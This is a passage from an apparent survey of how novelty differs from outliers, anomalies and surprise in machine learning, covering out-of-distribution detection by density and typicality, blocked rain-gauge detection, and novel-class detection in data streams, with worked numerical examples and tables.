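- A spatio-temporal transformation changes the setting, for example by making the currents stronger.
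- A structural transformation adds or removes kinds of object, such as an unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers.
- A process transformation changes how things behave. Near a volcanic vent, for instance, new chemical reactions may damage the batteries.
- A constraint transformation changes what can happen or what agents aim for, such as the temperature above which a reaction occurs.

This lets experimenters produce novelties on purpose and ask which kinds are hardest. Langley suggests, for example, that agents will recover more easily from new categories of object than from new processes. Experimenters can use Boult and colleagues' definitions to classify a state they already have, but not to generate one.

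*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) turns this approach into a formal language. R-transformations change how the environment works, for example when a sideways force begins to act on the cart. T-transformations change how scenarios arise, for example when poles begin to start at steeper angles. The change in starting angles would score zero on the CartPole dissimilarity measure, which excludes starting positions by design.

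Molineaux and colleagues argue that two agents can't face the same agent-relative novelty unless they have identical past experience, so a fair comparison needs a definition that leaves experience out. They accept that only an agent-relative definition can show how prepared a given agent is. For example, a vehicle that had already worked near volcanic vents would undergo the same transformation as a newcomer but find nothing new in it.

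Boult and colleagues object that any theory which generates novelties from a list of worlds and transformations must be incomplete, because such a list is itself a closed world. They compare their own definitions to an equation such as $f(x, y) = 0$, which defines a shape whether or not anybody has a procedure for drawing it. They are right about completeness, but a list can still be useful, because a change that designers have listed can be new to the agent. Their objection also applies in part to their own framework, because whoever specifies the world state has to choose its variables, and a change in an omitted variable won't register as a world novelty.

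Langley's research problem is narrower than the accompanying definition of novelty because it covers only sudden changes that degrade an agent's performance. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) keeps this condition and gives examples such as a drone in the Amazon whose rotor catches in a spider's web. Changed gravity in CartPole would be a transformation, but it would not pose this kind of problem for the agent that kept its pole upright.

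### Novelty as the failure of every hypothesis

In their 2025 paper on information and novelty, Prijatelj and colleagues replace the three spaces with one general kind of space. A researcher can use one such space each for the world, the observations and the agent, and then specify how the three connect. Their main addition concerns an agent that learns by testing hypotheses, each of which is a program that could have produced the observations. The agent identifies novelty when it has ruled out every hypothesis in its set.

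In the simplest case, the agent compares a string of symbols with each string it knows, discards a candidate at the first mismatch and declares the string novel when no candidate remains. Recognizing novelty is harder when the observations depend on chance. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 90% of the time, and then sees 20 heads in 100 tosses. If it only updates the relative probabilities of the two hypotheses, it becomes almost certain of 60%, because 90% fits even worse. But a 60% coin should give about 60 heads, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the result is about eight standard deviations too low. Neither hypothesis is credible, and the agent should conclude that its set of hypotheses is what statisticians call misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the right one.

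Prijatelj and colleagues also reject a hypothesis when the observations fit it too well. A run of 100 heads is the most probable single sequence under both hypotheses, but it counts against both because each predicts some tails.

This method can detect novelty in a pattern even when every item in it is familiar, as heads and tails are to an agent that has seen many coin tosses. Boult and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the world state include information about distributions, but they leave that choice to whoever applies the framework. Prijatelj and colleagues also calculate how many observations an agent can expect to need to detect the novelty. The number grows as the true process gets closer to a known hypothesis, so it takes many tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 61% of the time from one that does so 60% of the time.

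Whether a result is novel still depends on the agent. If an agent allowed for any percentage of heads, it would take 20 heads in 100 flips as evidence that the coin lands heads about 20% of the time, and nothing would be novel. The mathematics covers finite sets of hypotheses, and processes whose statistics stay stable over time. It doesn't measure regret, so it can't show whether a wrong hypothesis would lead to a bad decision. Prijatelj and colleagues leave to future work how an agent should form a new hypothesis after it has ruled out all the old ones.

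## Outliers: rare or extreme values that may be well known

An agent that tests hypotheses detects novelty when its observations are too improbable under all of them. As a shortcut, many practical detectors fit one probability distribution to the known data and treat an input as novel if it is improbable under that distribution. Such an input is a statistical outlier, but outliers need not be novel, and an input from an unknown class can have ordinary values.

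### Two definitions of an outlier

The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, defines an outlier as an observation that lies an abnormal distance from the other values in a random sample (*What are outliers in the data?*). The analyst has to decide which distances are abnormal, and a common cutoff is three standard deviations from the mean. By this rule, a large sample from a bell curve will usually contain a few outliers even if nothing has gone wrong.

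Another definition uses probability density, which is probability per unit of length (or of area or volume, if there are several features). Analysts usually estimate the density of the data and count a point as an outlier if its density is at or below a threshold (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). They often set the threshold so that 95% of the distribution has a density above it.

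The 95% figure alone doesn't determine which points are outliers. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the range from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of the distribution, but so does everything below 1.64. So does everything outside the range from −0.06 to 0.06, which would make the values closest to the mean the outliers. The density rule picks the first range because it keeps the densest points.

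Both definitions compare a value with a dataset or a distribution fitted to one, not with what a learner knows. An outlier may be one of the learner's training examples.

### The chief executive's salary

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between outliers and novel inputs with a chief executive's salary. Suppose a company's other staff earn 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the chief executive earns 2,000,000. The executive's salary is (2,000,000 − 50,000)/10,000 = 195 standard deviations above the staff mean, but it isn't novel to the payroll program, which pays it every month. Liu and colleagues add that unknown outliers are novel. A payment of 2,000,000 to somebody who isn't on the payroll would be an example. A fraudulent payment of 50,000 to an invented employee would also have an unknown payee, but it wouldn't be an outlier because it equals the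 staff mean.

A detector that keeps only a summary of its training data can mistake the executive's salary for a novel input. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, and the program stores the mean and standard deviation of all their salaries, including the executive's. The executive's salary raises the mean to about 52,000 and the standard deviation to about 62,000, but it still scores 31. At a threshold of 3, the program would therefore classify one of its own training examples as novel. If the program instead stored every salary and measured the distance to the nearest one, the executive's salary would score 0.

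Whether a value counts as an outlier also depends on the size of the dataset. In a company of ten, the executive's salary would raise the standard deviation to about 617,000, and its score would be only 2.8. At a threshold of 3 it would not be an outlier, although neither the salary nor the program's knowledge of it has changed.

### Improbable but familiar

Barto and colleagues argue more generally against equating novelty with low probability. They accept that a learner is less likely to have a memory of an improbable event. But an event that happened only once, and was very different from everything else, may be vividly memorable even though its estimated probability of happening again is low. Suppose a hotel clerk has seen 10,000 guests arrive, one of them on horseback. Going by frequency, the next guest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving on horseback, but if that happens, the clerk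 will remember the first time.

Barto and colleagues also object that a probability model has to be able to represent every possible input before it receives any. A model of animals' heights can assign a low density to a height of 400 cm, but it can't assign any density to stripes. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by defining the model over raw sensor readings, since any picture a camera can take is some combination of pixel values. Barto and colleagues doubt that biological memory works this way. They argue that novelty may cause a brain to form new representations, which a fixed set of possibilities doesn't allow.

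They allow that treating improbable inputs as novel may work well in machine learning, but they object that it describes novelty badly. They think surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, is better understood as a measure of surprise. The horseback example supports their objection, because the event's low probability doesn't make it novel. The example doesn't show whether improbability is at least a good warning sign that an input comes from an unknown class.

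### Unknown inputs that are not outliers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use a simple example to show that it can be a poor one. The known data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Newcomers from an unknown class follow N(2,1), which has the same shape but is centred on 2. Dividing the newcomers' density at a point $x$ by the known data's density gives a likelihood ratio:

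$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

| $x$ | Density under known data | Density under newcomers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 1/2,981 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 1/7.4 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 54.6 |

The point −3 is more extreme than 2, and its density under the known data is 12 times lower. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the known data than under the newcomers, while 2 is about 7.4 times more likely under the newcomers. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would flag −3 and accept 2. It would also accept about 84% of all newcomers.

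The points −3 and 3 have exactly the same density under the known data, so a detector that uses only this density must treat them alike. Yet −3 almost certainly belongs to the known data, while 3 is 55 times likelier under the newcomers. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} \times \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{known})}$$

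The density of the known data is only one of the four quantities on the right. Whatever that density is at a given point, the newcomers' density there could be much higher or lower, which would change the answer. The answer also depends on how common newcomers are. If they make up one input in a hundred, the odds that an input of 2 is a newcomer are 7.4 × 1/99, a probability of about 7%.

Li and colleagues also find that the best model of the known data isn't the best detector. Suppose a detector models the known data as N(μ,1) and flags points with low density. Setting μ to 0 describes the data perfectly and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If μ is instead a huge negative number, the model fits the data badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across the data. The detector therefore ranks points by how far right they lie, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

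This works only because the newcomers are on the right. If they were centred on −2, the absurd model would score 0.08, while the accurate one would still score 0.86. If they were equally likely to be on either side, flagging the points furthest from 0 would be the best possible rule. An outlier detector is therefore a reasonable choice if you expect newcomers on all sides of the known data, but the known data can't confirm that expectation.

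### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Another weakness of density is that it depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 10 and 30 cm. Every side length has the same density, 0.05 per centimetre, so no tile is an outlier by side length. If we describe the tiles by area instead, the large ones have a lower density. Tiles with sides of 10 to 11 cm cover a range of 21 cm² in area, while those with sides of 29 to 30 cm cover a range of 59 cm², yet both groups contain the same share of the tiles.

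The general rule for converting a density from $x$ to a new coordinate $z = f(x)$ is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{df}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces the single derivative. For the tiles, $z$ is the side squared, so the derivative is twice the side. The density is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per cm² for the smallest tiles and 0.05/60 = 0.0008 for the largest. A detector that flags the least dense 5% would flag tiles with sides above 29 cm. If the factory instead recorded the number of tiles that fit along a metre, the smallest tiles would have the lowest density and the detector would flag those with sides below 11 cm.

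Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem is general. Under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point in a distribution the same density. Another can give each point almost any density a designer chooses. They also prove that, with two or more features, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an outlier and an ordinary point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results hold even when the density is known exactly, so more data or a better model wouldn't help.

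Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a sound method should, given unlimited data, give the same result in any reversible coordinates, because these all carry the same information. Novelty does always depend on the learner's representation, and a learner with a fixed representation gets definite densities, but someone still has to justify that representation. Le Lan and Dinh object that designers rarely choose it to fit the task and often just use the pixels the camera produces.

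The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so a tile that is twice as likely to come from a rival factory is twice as likely whether we record its side or its area. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Christopher Bishop interpreted the density rule as a likelihood ratio in which the unknown data are spread uniformly. But tiles spread uniformly by side aren't spread uniformly by area, so the density rule depends on the coordinates because changing them changes its implicit assumption about the unknown data.

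Changing how finely a model divides its categories has a similar effect. Li and colleagues imagine known data covering 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, as are the breeds within each species, a model of breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. Every dog then looks 100 times more unusual than every cat. This difference doesn't help to detect other species, so Li and colleagues recommend modelling only the categories "dog" and "cat" for that purpose.

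### Density models of images

The two bell curves overlap, but newcomers can also lie entirely within the known data. If the known data follow N(0,1) and the newcomers cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of them lie where the known data are dense. A detector that flags low-density inputs then has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of model to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 collection). They then tested the models on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They expected the house numbers to receive lower densities than the animals and vehicles, but all three kinds of model gave them higher ones.

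Their main model was a flow, which turns images into simple random noise through reversible steps, so its density can be calculated exactly. They reported its results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs from the known collection averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the typical house number's density was higher by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. A model trained on house numbers also gave house numbers the higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for one type of flow partly by the variances of the two collections. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) summarises another common explanation, that models rely on backgrounds and other simple features, which unknown images may share.

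Li and colleagues asked whether better density models would do better, and tested three kinds:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** They took the representations that an image classifier had learned for 1,000 classes and fitted one bell-shaped cluster to each class. They then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured spread of the clusters, step by step, with a standard round shape. The worse the model described the known images, the better it detected unknown ones.
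- **Flows.** They trained flows of various sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, improving the fit made detection worse.
- **A diffusion model,** which generates images by removing noise step by step. They took an existing model that had learned from the same 1,000 classes as the classifier, and scored images by an approximation to their likelihood. It failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, although it did fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

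The mixture result is the most informative because it uses learned representations, which rules out raw pixels as the source of the fault. The round clusters happened to suit the unknown images in this test, much as the absurd value of μ suited newcomers on the right, so the result doesn't show that a worse model is better in general.

Density can also work well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a diffusion model's likelihoods closely matched biological measures of how unfamiliar the complexes were. Across eight datasets, they also tracked the accuracy of a separate program that predicts how strongly molecules bind. Likelihood can therefore be useful despite its failures with images, but somebody has to check it against the kind of unknown input that matters.

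### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

One reply is that detectors should look for typical densities instead of high ones. In many dimensions, the densest point can be one that almost never occurs. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each from N(0,1). The densest image has 0 everywhere, but real samples nearly all lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from it. A typicality test therefore flags an image if its density is unusually high or unusually low. Its score is

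$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the known data. The image with 0 everywhere gets a bad score on this test despite having the highest density.

According to *LACToS* (2026), a paper on finding unusual regions within images, typicality detects unknown images better than likelihood does, especially in high dimensions. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found that this depends on the images. They trained a flow on each of three image collections and measured the AUROC of several scores, including their own, SITN, which uses the flow to turn an image into noise and checks whether the result looks like ordinary random noise.

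| Known images | Unknown images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| Faces | Animals and vehicles | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

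Typicality largely fixed the failure on house numbers, but it did worse than guessing when the known images were animals and vehicles and the unknown ones were faces. The two sets of likelihoods overlapped, and when the likelihoods of the unknown images are more tightly concentrated, those images can look more typical than the known ones. In the test with house numbers, the images that scored as least typical were photographs with plain backgrounds from the known collection. They were outliers in likelihood, as the chief executive is in salary.

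Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of which statistic should be typical. The image with 0 everywhere has a very unusual distance from the centre but a normal average. An image with 1 everywhere has a typical distance of exactly 55, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. The formula above avoids this choice by using the density, but then the result changes with the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that every image passes the test in coordinates that spread the data evenly.

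Researchers also disagree about whether typicality explains the original failure. Bomatter and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues instead attributed the failure to errors in the models' estimates. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar argument assumes that known and unknown images never overlap. They doubt this assumption because even slight noise would make every image possible in both collections.

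A likelihood ratio avoids the problem with coordinates, but it needs a second density for the unknown data. Le Lan and Dinh call that density an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, and they cite a proof that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution. Some methods train a second model on examples of unknown data, but Bomatter and colleagues say such examples are usually unavailable.

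The "complexity correction" in the table avoids this by using an image compressor as the second model. Simple images compress well, so the correction offsets the high likelihood that density models give them. It raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782 when the known images were animals and vehicles, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 when the known images were faces.

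## Anomalies: one-off events, faults and the first member of a new class

The right response to a strange reading often depends on what produced it, and density describes only where the value lies. An observation is an anomaly when people suspect that a different process, such as a fault or a fraud, produced it. Confirming this usually takes investigation, because the reading alone rarely reveals its origin.

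### Where the definitions conflict

In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly more broadly, as any observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and list "outlier" and "novelty" as other names for it. They also use the example of a detector whose normal data are cats to explain how some researchers distinguish the three terms. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from the same distribution. A new breed of cat is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed.

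Ruff and colleagues nevertheless drop the distinction, because essentially the same methods detect all three. They apply the density rule for outliers and call any point it flags an anomaly. That is reasonable for a review of detection methods, but it leaves open what to do with a point once it is detected.

The density rule also conflicts with the definition by origin. It counts the LaPerm as an anomaly although nothing unusual produced it, and it doesn't count a fault that produces ordinary readings. Sometimes nobody knows whether the origin was unusual. Ruff and colleagues give the long-term survivor of a disease as an example of a valuable anomaly, but such a patient might have an unusual biology or might just be at the lucky end of the normal range.

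Ruff and colleagues also use "novelty" differently, tying it to a change in the distribution, whereas in the relational sense a dog is novel to any learner that has encountered only cats.

Liu and colleagues describe anomalies as outliers or as instances that are "one off and never repeated". But Ruff and colleagues also recognise group anomalies, such as a cluster of related attacks on a computer network, and those attacks are not one-offs.

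### Why a one-off founds no class

Liu and colleagues add that a one-off event may be technically novel without resulting in a new class. Suppose a guest's parrot escapes and flies past the hotel robot. The parrot is novel because nothing the robot knows accounts for it. But if no parrot ever comes back, the robot will never use a "parrot" class to label anything.

A one-off event and the first member of a new class differ in whether similar inputs appear later. Ruff and colleagues mention a similar idea from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who claimed that persistent anomalies drive scientific revolutions.

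Recurrence doesn't show that the cause is a new kind of thing, though, because faults recur too. One of the most common weather station faults also produces a completely ordinary reading.

### Blocked rain gauges

When dust or debris blocks a rain gauge, it reports zero. Zero is also the most common correct reading in most places, so it is neither an outlier among the gauge's readings nor an unfamiliar value. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studied how to detect blocked gauges, in work with Thomas Dietterich and others. Checking the range of values can't detect them, so the methods compare each gauge with its neighbours. This is still difficult because it can rain at one station while another a few kilometres away stays dry.

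Tematelewo illustrates the comparison with five invented gauges, of which A and B are blocked.

| Day | A (mm) | B (mm) | C (mm) | D (mm) | E (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

On day 2 nobody could detect the blockage from the readings. A's zero that day is correct, even though the gauge is broken. On the other days A and B stand out, but a program that compares each gauge only with its two nearest neighbours can be misled. D's nearest neighbours are A and B, so D looks faulty, but the mismatch could mean either that D is broken or that both A and B are. Similar comparisons for the other gauges leave two smallest explanations, that A and B are broken or that A and D are. A completely blocked gauge can't report rain, as D did, so A and B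 are the broken ones.

A's zero is an outlier if the data point is the whole row of readings rather than a single number, and some of the methods treat the data this way. Whether the fault is visible therefore depends on the representation, as it did with the zebra's stripes. But if all five gauges were blocked, every row would look like day 2.

The simplest method takes the median of the neighbouring gauges' readings. If the median is above zero, the day counts as wet, and a gauge that reads zero on several wet days in a row triggers an alarm. On day 1 the median of the other four gauges is 2.85 mm, so A's zero is suspicious. If C and D were blocked too, the median would be zero, the day would count as dry and A would pass.

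Other methods predict how much rain each gauge should have recorded:

- The conditional mixture model uses up to five of the nearest stations. It estimates first whether it rained and then how much.
- Kernel regression averages the other stations' readings and gives nearby stations more weight.
- The joint Gaussian model fits one multivariate bell curve to the whole network and predicts each gauge from all the others.
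- Two joint-inference methods add a level of trust to the kernel and Gaussian models. Every gauge starts with full trust. One that disagrees with its prediction loses trust and counts for less in the next round.

Tematelewo tested these methods on a year of carefully checked data from 81 stations in Oklahoma and simulated blockages by replacing correct readings with zeros. The table gives the average number of days before an alarm when a method had to catch 95% of the blocked gauges with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. In the test with isolated faults, 15% of the gauges were blocked.

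| Method | Isolated faults | Cluster of 3 | Cluster of 8 | Cluster of 8 at the network's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mixture | 23 | 37 | failed | failed |
| Kernel regression | 63 | 76 | 74 | failed |
| Joint Gaussian | 66 | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| Joint inference, kernel | 36 | 43 | 70 | failed |
| Joint inference, Gaussian | 44 | 67 | 42 | 50 |

The conditional mixture model was fastest at detecting isolated faults and the cluster of three. It failed on clusters of six or more, where a gauge's five nearest neighbours may all be blocked. Joint inference does better because the gauges on the rim of a cluster still have working neighbours outside it. It detects the faults on the rim first, which then makes those further in detectable. Clusters at the edge of the network have fewer working neighbours, and in a smaller network of 23 stations in Kenya, no method could handle edge clusters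 of four or five gauges, even with a false alarm rate of up to 20%.

These figures show the effect of clustering more reliably than they show the exact delays. Another chapter of the thesis, which defines the false alarm rate differently, reports delays of only 12 days for the mixture model and 10 for the joint Gaussian model on isolated faults in Oklahoma.

An anomaly can be familiar or novel. Technicians know blockages well, for example, so "blocked gauge" could be a known class. Tematelewo contrasts two approaches to diagnosis. The first matches observations to models of known faults, much as a doctor matches symptoms to diseases, so it can't diagnose a fault that nobody has described. The second models only correct behaviour and treats any observation that contradicts the model as evidence of a fault, so it can also detect new faults.

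### Buffering and clustering in a data stream

A network of gauges provides comparisons on the same day. When inputs arrive one at a time from a single source, a program has to compare them with later inputs instead. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, do this with a program called ECSMiner:

1. The program trains several classifiers, each on one labelled chunk of the stream. If a new input resembles the training data, the classifiers label it by majority vote.
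2. An input far from the training data is a "raw outlier". The program filters out raw outliers that may result from noise or from gradual change in a known class, and puts the rest in a buffer.
3. It checks whether the buffered inputs lie close to each other (cohesion) and far from the known classes (separation).
4. If enough of them do, and most of the classifiers agree, it declares a new class and assigns them to it.
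5. Each input has a deadline. If too few similar inputs have arrived by then, the program has to classify it without a new class to put it in.

The measure of closeness is the average distance from an input $x$ to its $q$ nearest neighbours in a class $c$:

$$\bar{D}_{c,q}(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x_i \in \lambda_{c,q}(x)} D(x, x_i)$$

Here $\lambda_{c,q}(x)$ is the set of those neighbours and $D$ is the distance between two inputs. A member of a new class should have a smaller average distance to its own class than to any known class.

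Suppose a program in Zhou's forest measures the length of each insect that enters a trap. It was trained on two species, with example lengths of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 mm for one and 11.8, 12.0 and 12.2 mm for the other. It buffers any insect whose length differs from every example by more than 1 mm, sets $q$ at 2 and needs three similar insects to form a class. Seven insects arrive, measuring 5.1, 8.3, 12.1, 19.0, 8.6, 5.0 and 8.5 mm. Three match known species, and the other four go into the buffer.

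| Buffered insect | Order of arrival | Average distance to two nearest in buffer | Average distance to two nearest in closest known species | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 mm | 2nd | 0.25 | 3.2 | new class |
| 19.0 mm | 4th | 10.45 | 6.9 | straggler |
| 8.6 mm | 5th | 0.20 | 3.3 | new class |
| 8.5 mm | 7th | 0.15 | 3.4 | new class |

After the fourth arrival, the buffer held only the 8.3 mm and 19.0 mm insects. The larger one had the higher novelty score because it was further from the known species, but the smaller one founded a class. If nothing like the larger one arrives before its deadline, the program drops it from the buffer.

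*MINAS*, by De Faria, Ponce de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama, uses a similar procedure. The program marks unexplained inputs as unknown and later uses groups of them to add "novelty patterns" to its model.

Cohesion shows that something has recurred, but not why. If the measuring device jammed at 19.0 mm and gave that reading three times, the readings would have perfect cohesion and the program would report a new species. A second trap could reveal the fault, just as neighbouring rain gauges reveal a blocked one. The zeros from a blocked gauge would never enter the buffer, because they match the known data.

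A recent successor, OWADD, leaves out the clustering. Komorniczak (2026) describes it in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. OWADD estimates the distribution of reconstruction errors in the first batch of data, then flags any later input whose error is improbable under that distribution. It saves memory by storing one error per input instead of all the input's features. But it judges each input separately, so it can't distinguish a one-off from a member of a new class. The autoencoder that recognises unknown inputs learns a new class only after confirmation from outside the method. Komorniczak also cites a 2025 method by Shang, Zhang and Lu that detects both new classes and changes in known ones.

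Komorniczak compared OWADD with the two older programs on simulated streams. The table shows the results for streams in which five new classes appeared.

| Method | Known inputs accepted, classes close together | Unknown inputs flagged, classes close together | Known inputs accepted, classes far apart | Unknown inputs flagged, classes far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 73% | 47% | 69% | 99.6% |
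| MINAS | 97% | 6% | 97% | 80% |
| OWADD | 81% | 42% | 84% | 92% |

Across all the streams, Komorniczak found no statistically significant difference between OWADD and ECSMiner in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two shares. The programs learned only from the first batch, although ECSMiner normally keeps learning from labels that arrive later. The unknown inputs all belonged to new classes, so the test doesn't show how well clustering screens out one-off inputs.

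### The cost of waiting

Two forests could have identical trap records, each ending with an insect 8.3 mm long, even though more such insects will follow in only one of them. Any program that uses only the current input and the past record must classify the latest input the same way in both forests. More information, such as a photograph or the sensor's battery voltage, could help only if it differs between the two.

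A program can avoid learning classes from one-off events by waiting for more examples, though the harm caused by the delay depends on the task. If one unexplained insect in 50 belongs to a new species and the rest are one-offs, learning a class from each one would create 49 useless classes for every useful one. Waiting for three similar insects would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but if the new species were a pest, it would keep damaging trees in the meantime.

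The rain gauges show the same trade-off. When the conditional mixture model raised an alarm after one day of evidence, it usually detected blockages sooner, but its false alarm rate was mostly above 20%. In Kenya, with 5% of the gauges blocked, requiring four days of evidence reduced the rate to about 15%, with a delay of roughly 25 to 30 days. Waiting longer saves technicians wasted visits but leaves more wrong rainfall figures in the record.

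Masud and colleagues set a deadline, $T_c$, for classifying each input. Its true label becomes available after a time $T_l$. Both times are measured by the number of inputs that arrive in the meantime. They require $T_c < T_l$, because otherwise the program could just wait for the label. In credit card fraud, for example, the true label may become known only when a customer reports the transaction.

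In the insect example, a $T_c$ of 6 means that the program must decide on the second insect before the eighth arrives. The third member of its group arrives seventh, in time for the program to declare a new class. With a $T_c$ of 4, the program must decide before the sixth arrives, when the buffer holds only two similar insects, too few to declare a new class. A short deadline is worst for rare classes. If a new species enters the trap once a month and the buffer covers only a week, the program will drop every specimen as a one-off.

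A program can partly avoid this drawback by acting on an input before it learns a class from it. The forest monitor can call an expert about the first strange insect and wait for more specimens before it adds a species. It can also archive the insects it drops from the buffer, so that it can match a second specimen to the first a month later.

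## Surprise: familiar inputs that break an expectation

An input can stand out because the learner expected something else, even if the input is familiar and nothing is wrong with the process that produced it. Barto and colleagues give the example of a driver who presses the unlock button on a car key and then finds the door locked. The driver has often found car doors locked, but didn't expect it right after pressing the button.

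### Comparing with memory or with a prediction

Barto and colleagues argue that novelty and surprise come from different comparisons. A learner detects novelty by comparing an input with its memory, and the input is novel if nothing in memory is close enough to it. The learner detects surprise by comparing the input with a prediction it has already made. An input that differs from the prediction is surprising, whether it is familiar or novel.

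Predictions usually concern a particular time. Someone who hears a doorbell expects a visitor in the next minute, and would be surprised to find nobody there. Searching memory to check whether a face is novel gives the same result whenever the face appears, unless the memory has faded. According to Barto and colleagues, novelty tends to help a learner form new representations, while surprise tends to help it improve its predictions.

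Since predictions come from past experience, surprise might seem to be a comparison with memory after all. But a learner can make a prediction without searching its memory for past cases. Barto and colleagues use the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, from 1972, as an example. Each cue, such as a tone, has a strength that reflects how well it has predicted some event, such as a puff of air to the eye. The strengths of all the cues present add up to a prediction, $V$. After each trial, the strength of cue $i$ changes by

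$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta (\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the event that occurred, $\alpha_i$ for how noticeable the cue is and $\beta$ for the speed of learning. The difference $\lambda - V$ is the surprise. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha_i\beta$ is 0.5. A tone that comes before every puff has a strength of 0.5 after one trial, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five. If a light then appears together with the tone, the surprise is only 0.03, so the light gains a strength of less than 0.02. Real animals also fail to learn about the light, an effect known as Kamin blocking. The model computes surprise from a few stored strengths, and these can't show whether the animal has met a given combination of cues before.

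A surprising event can be more common than the expected one. In a comic piece by Peter Schickele, a well-known Beethoven theme leads into a banal ending, and listeners burst out laughing. Barto and colleagues cite a study by Huron, who put the probability of Beethoven's continuation in Western music at less than 0.007. The banal ending is much more common, but listeners who know the symphony expect Beethoven's.

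### A deer in a city street

Liu and colleagues define contextual novelty as a case where the learner already knows both the input $x$ and the context $Q$, the probability $P(x|Q)$ is very low, and $x$ occurs in $Q$ anyway. Their example is a deer in a crowded city street. They note that people commonly call such an event a surprise.

Whether the deer is also novel depends on what we count as the input. A learner that knows deer will find a match for the animal in its memory, but it may find nothing similar to the whole scene. The scene is then novel in Berlyne's relative sense, because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Barto and colleagues see the same ambiguity in brains. A brain might look for a stored "deer in a street" and find none, which would be novelty. Or the street might bring to mind the usual cars and pedestrians, and the deer would not match them, which would be surprise.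 Barto and colleagues think both may happen at once.

But even the whole scene need not be novel when $P(x|Q)$ is low. A resident may remember a deer in the same street from an earlier winter, just as the hotel clerk remembers the guest on horseback. Conversely, if a zoo announces that it will lead a deer down a street where nobody has seen one, the scene will be new to the neighbours but not improbable. The definition therefore describes surprise rather than novelty.

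### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal measures how improbable an input was in its context:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log P(x \mid \text{context})$$

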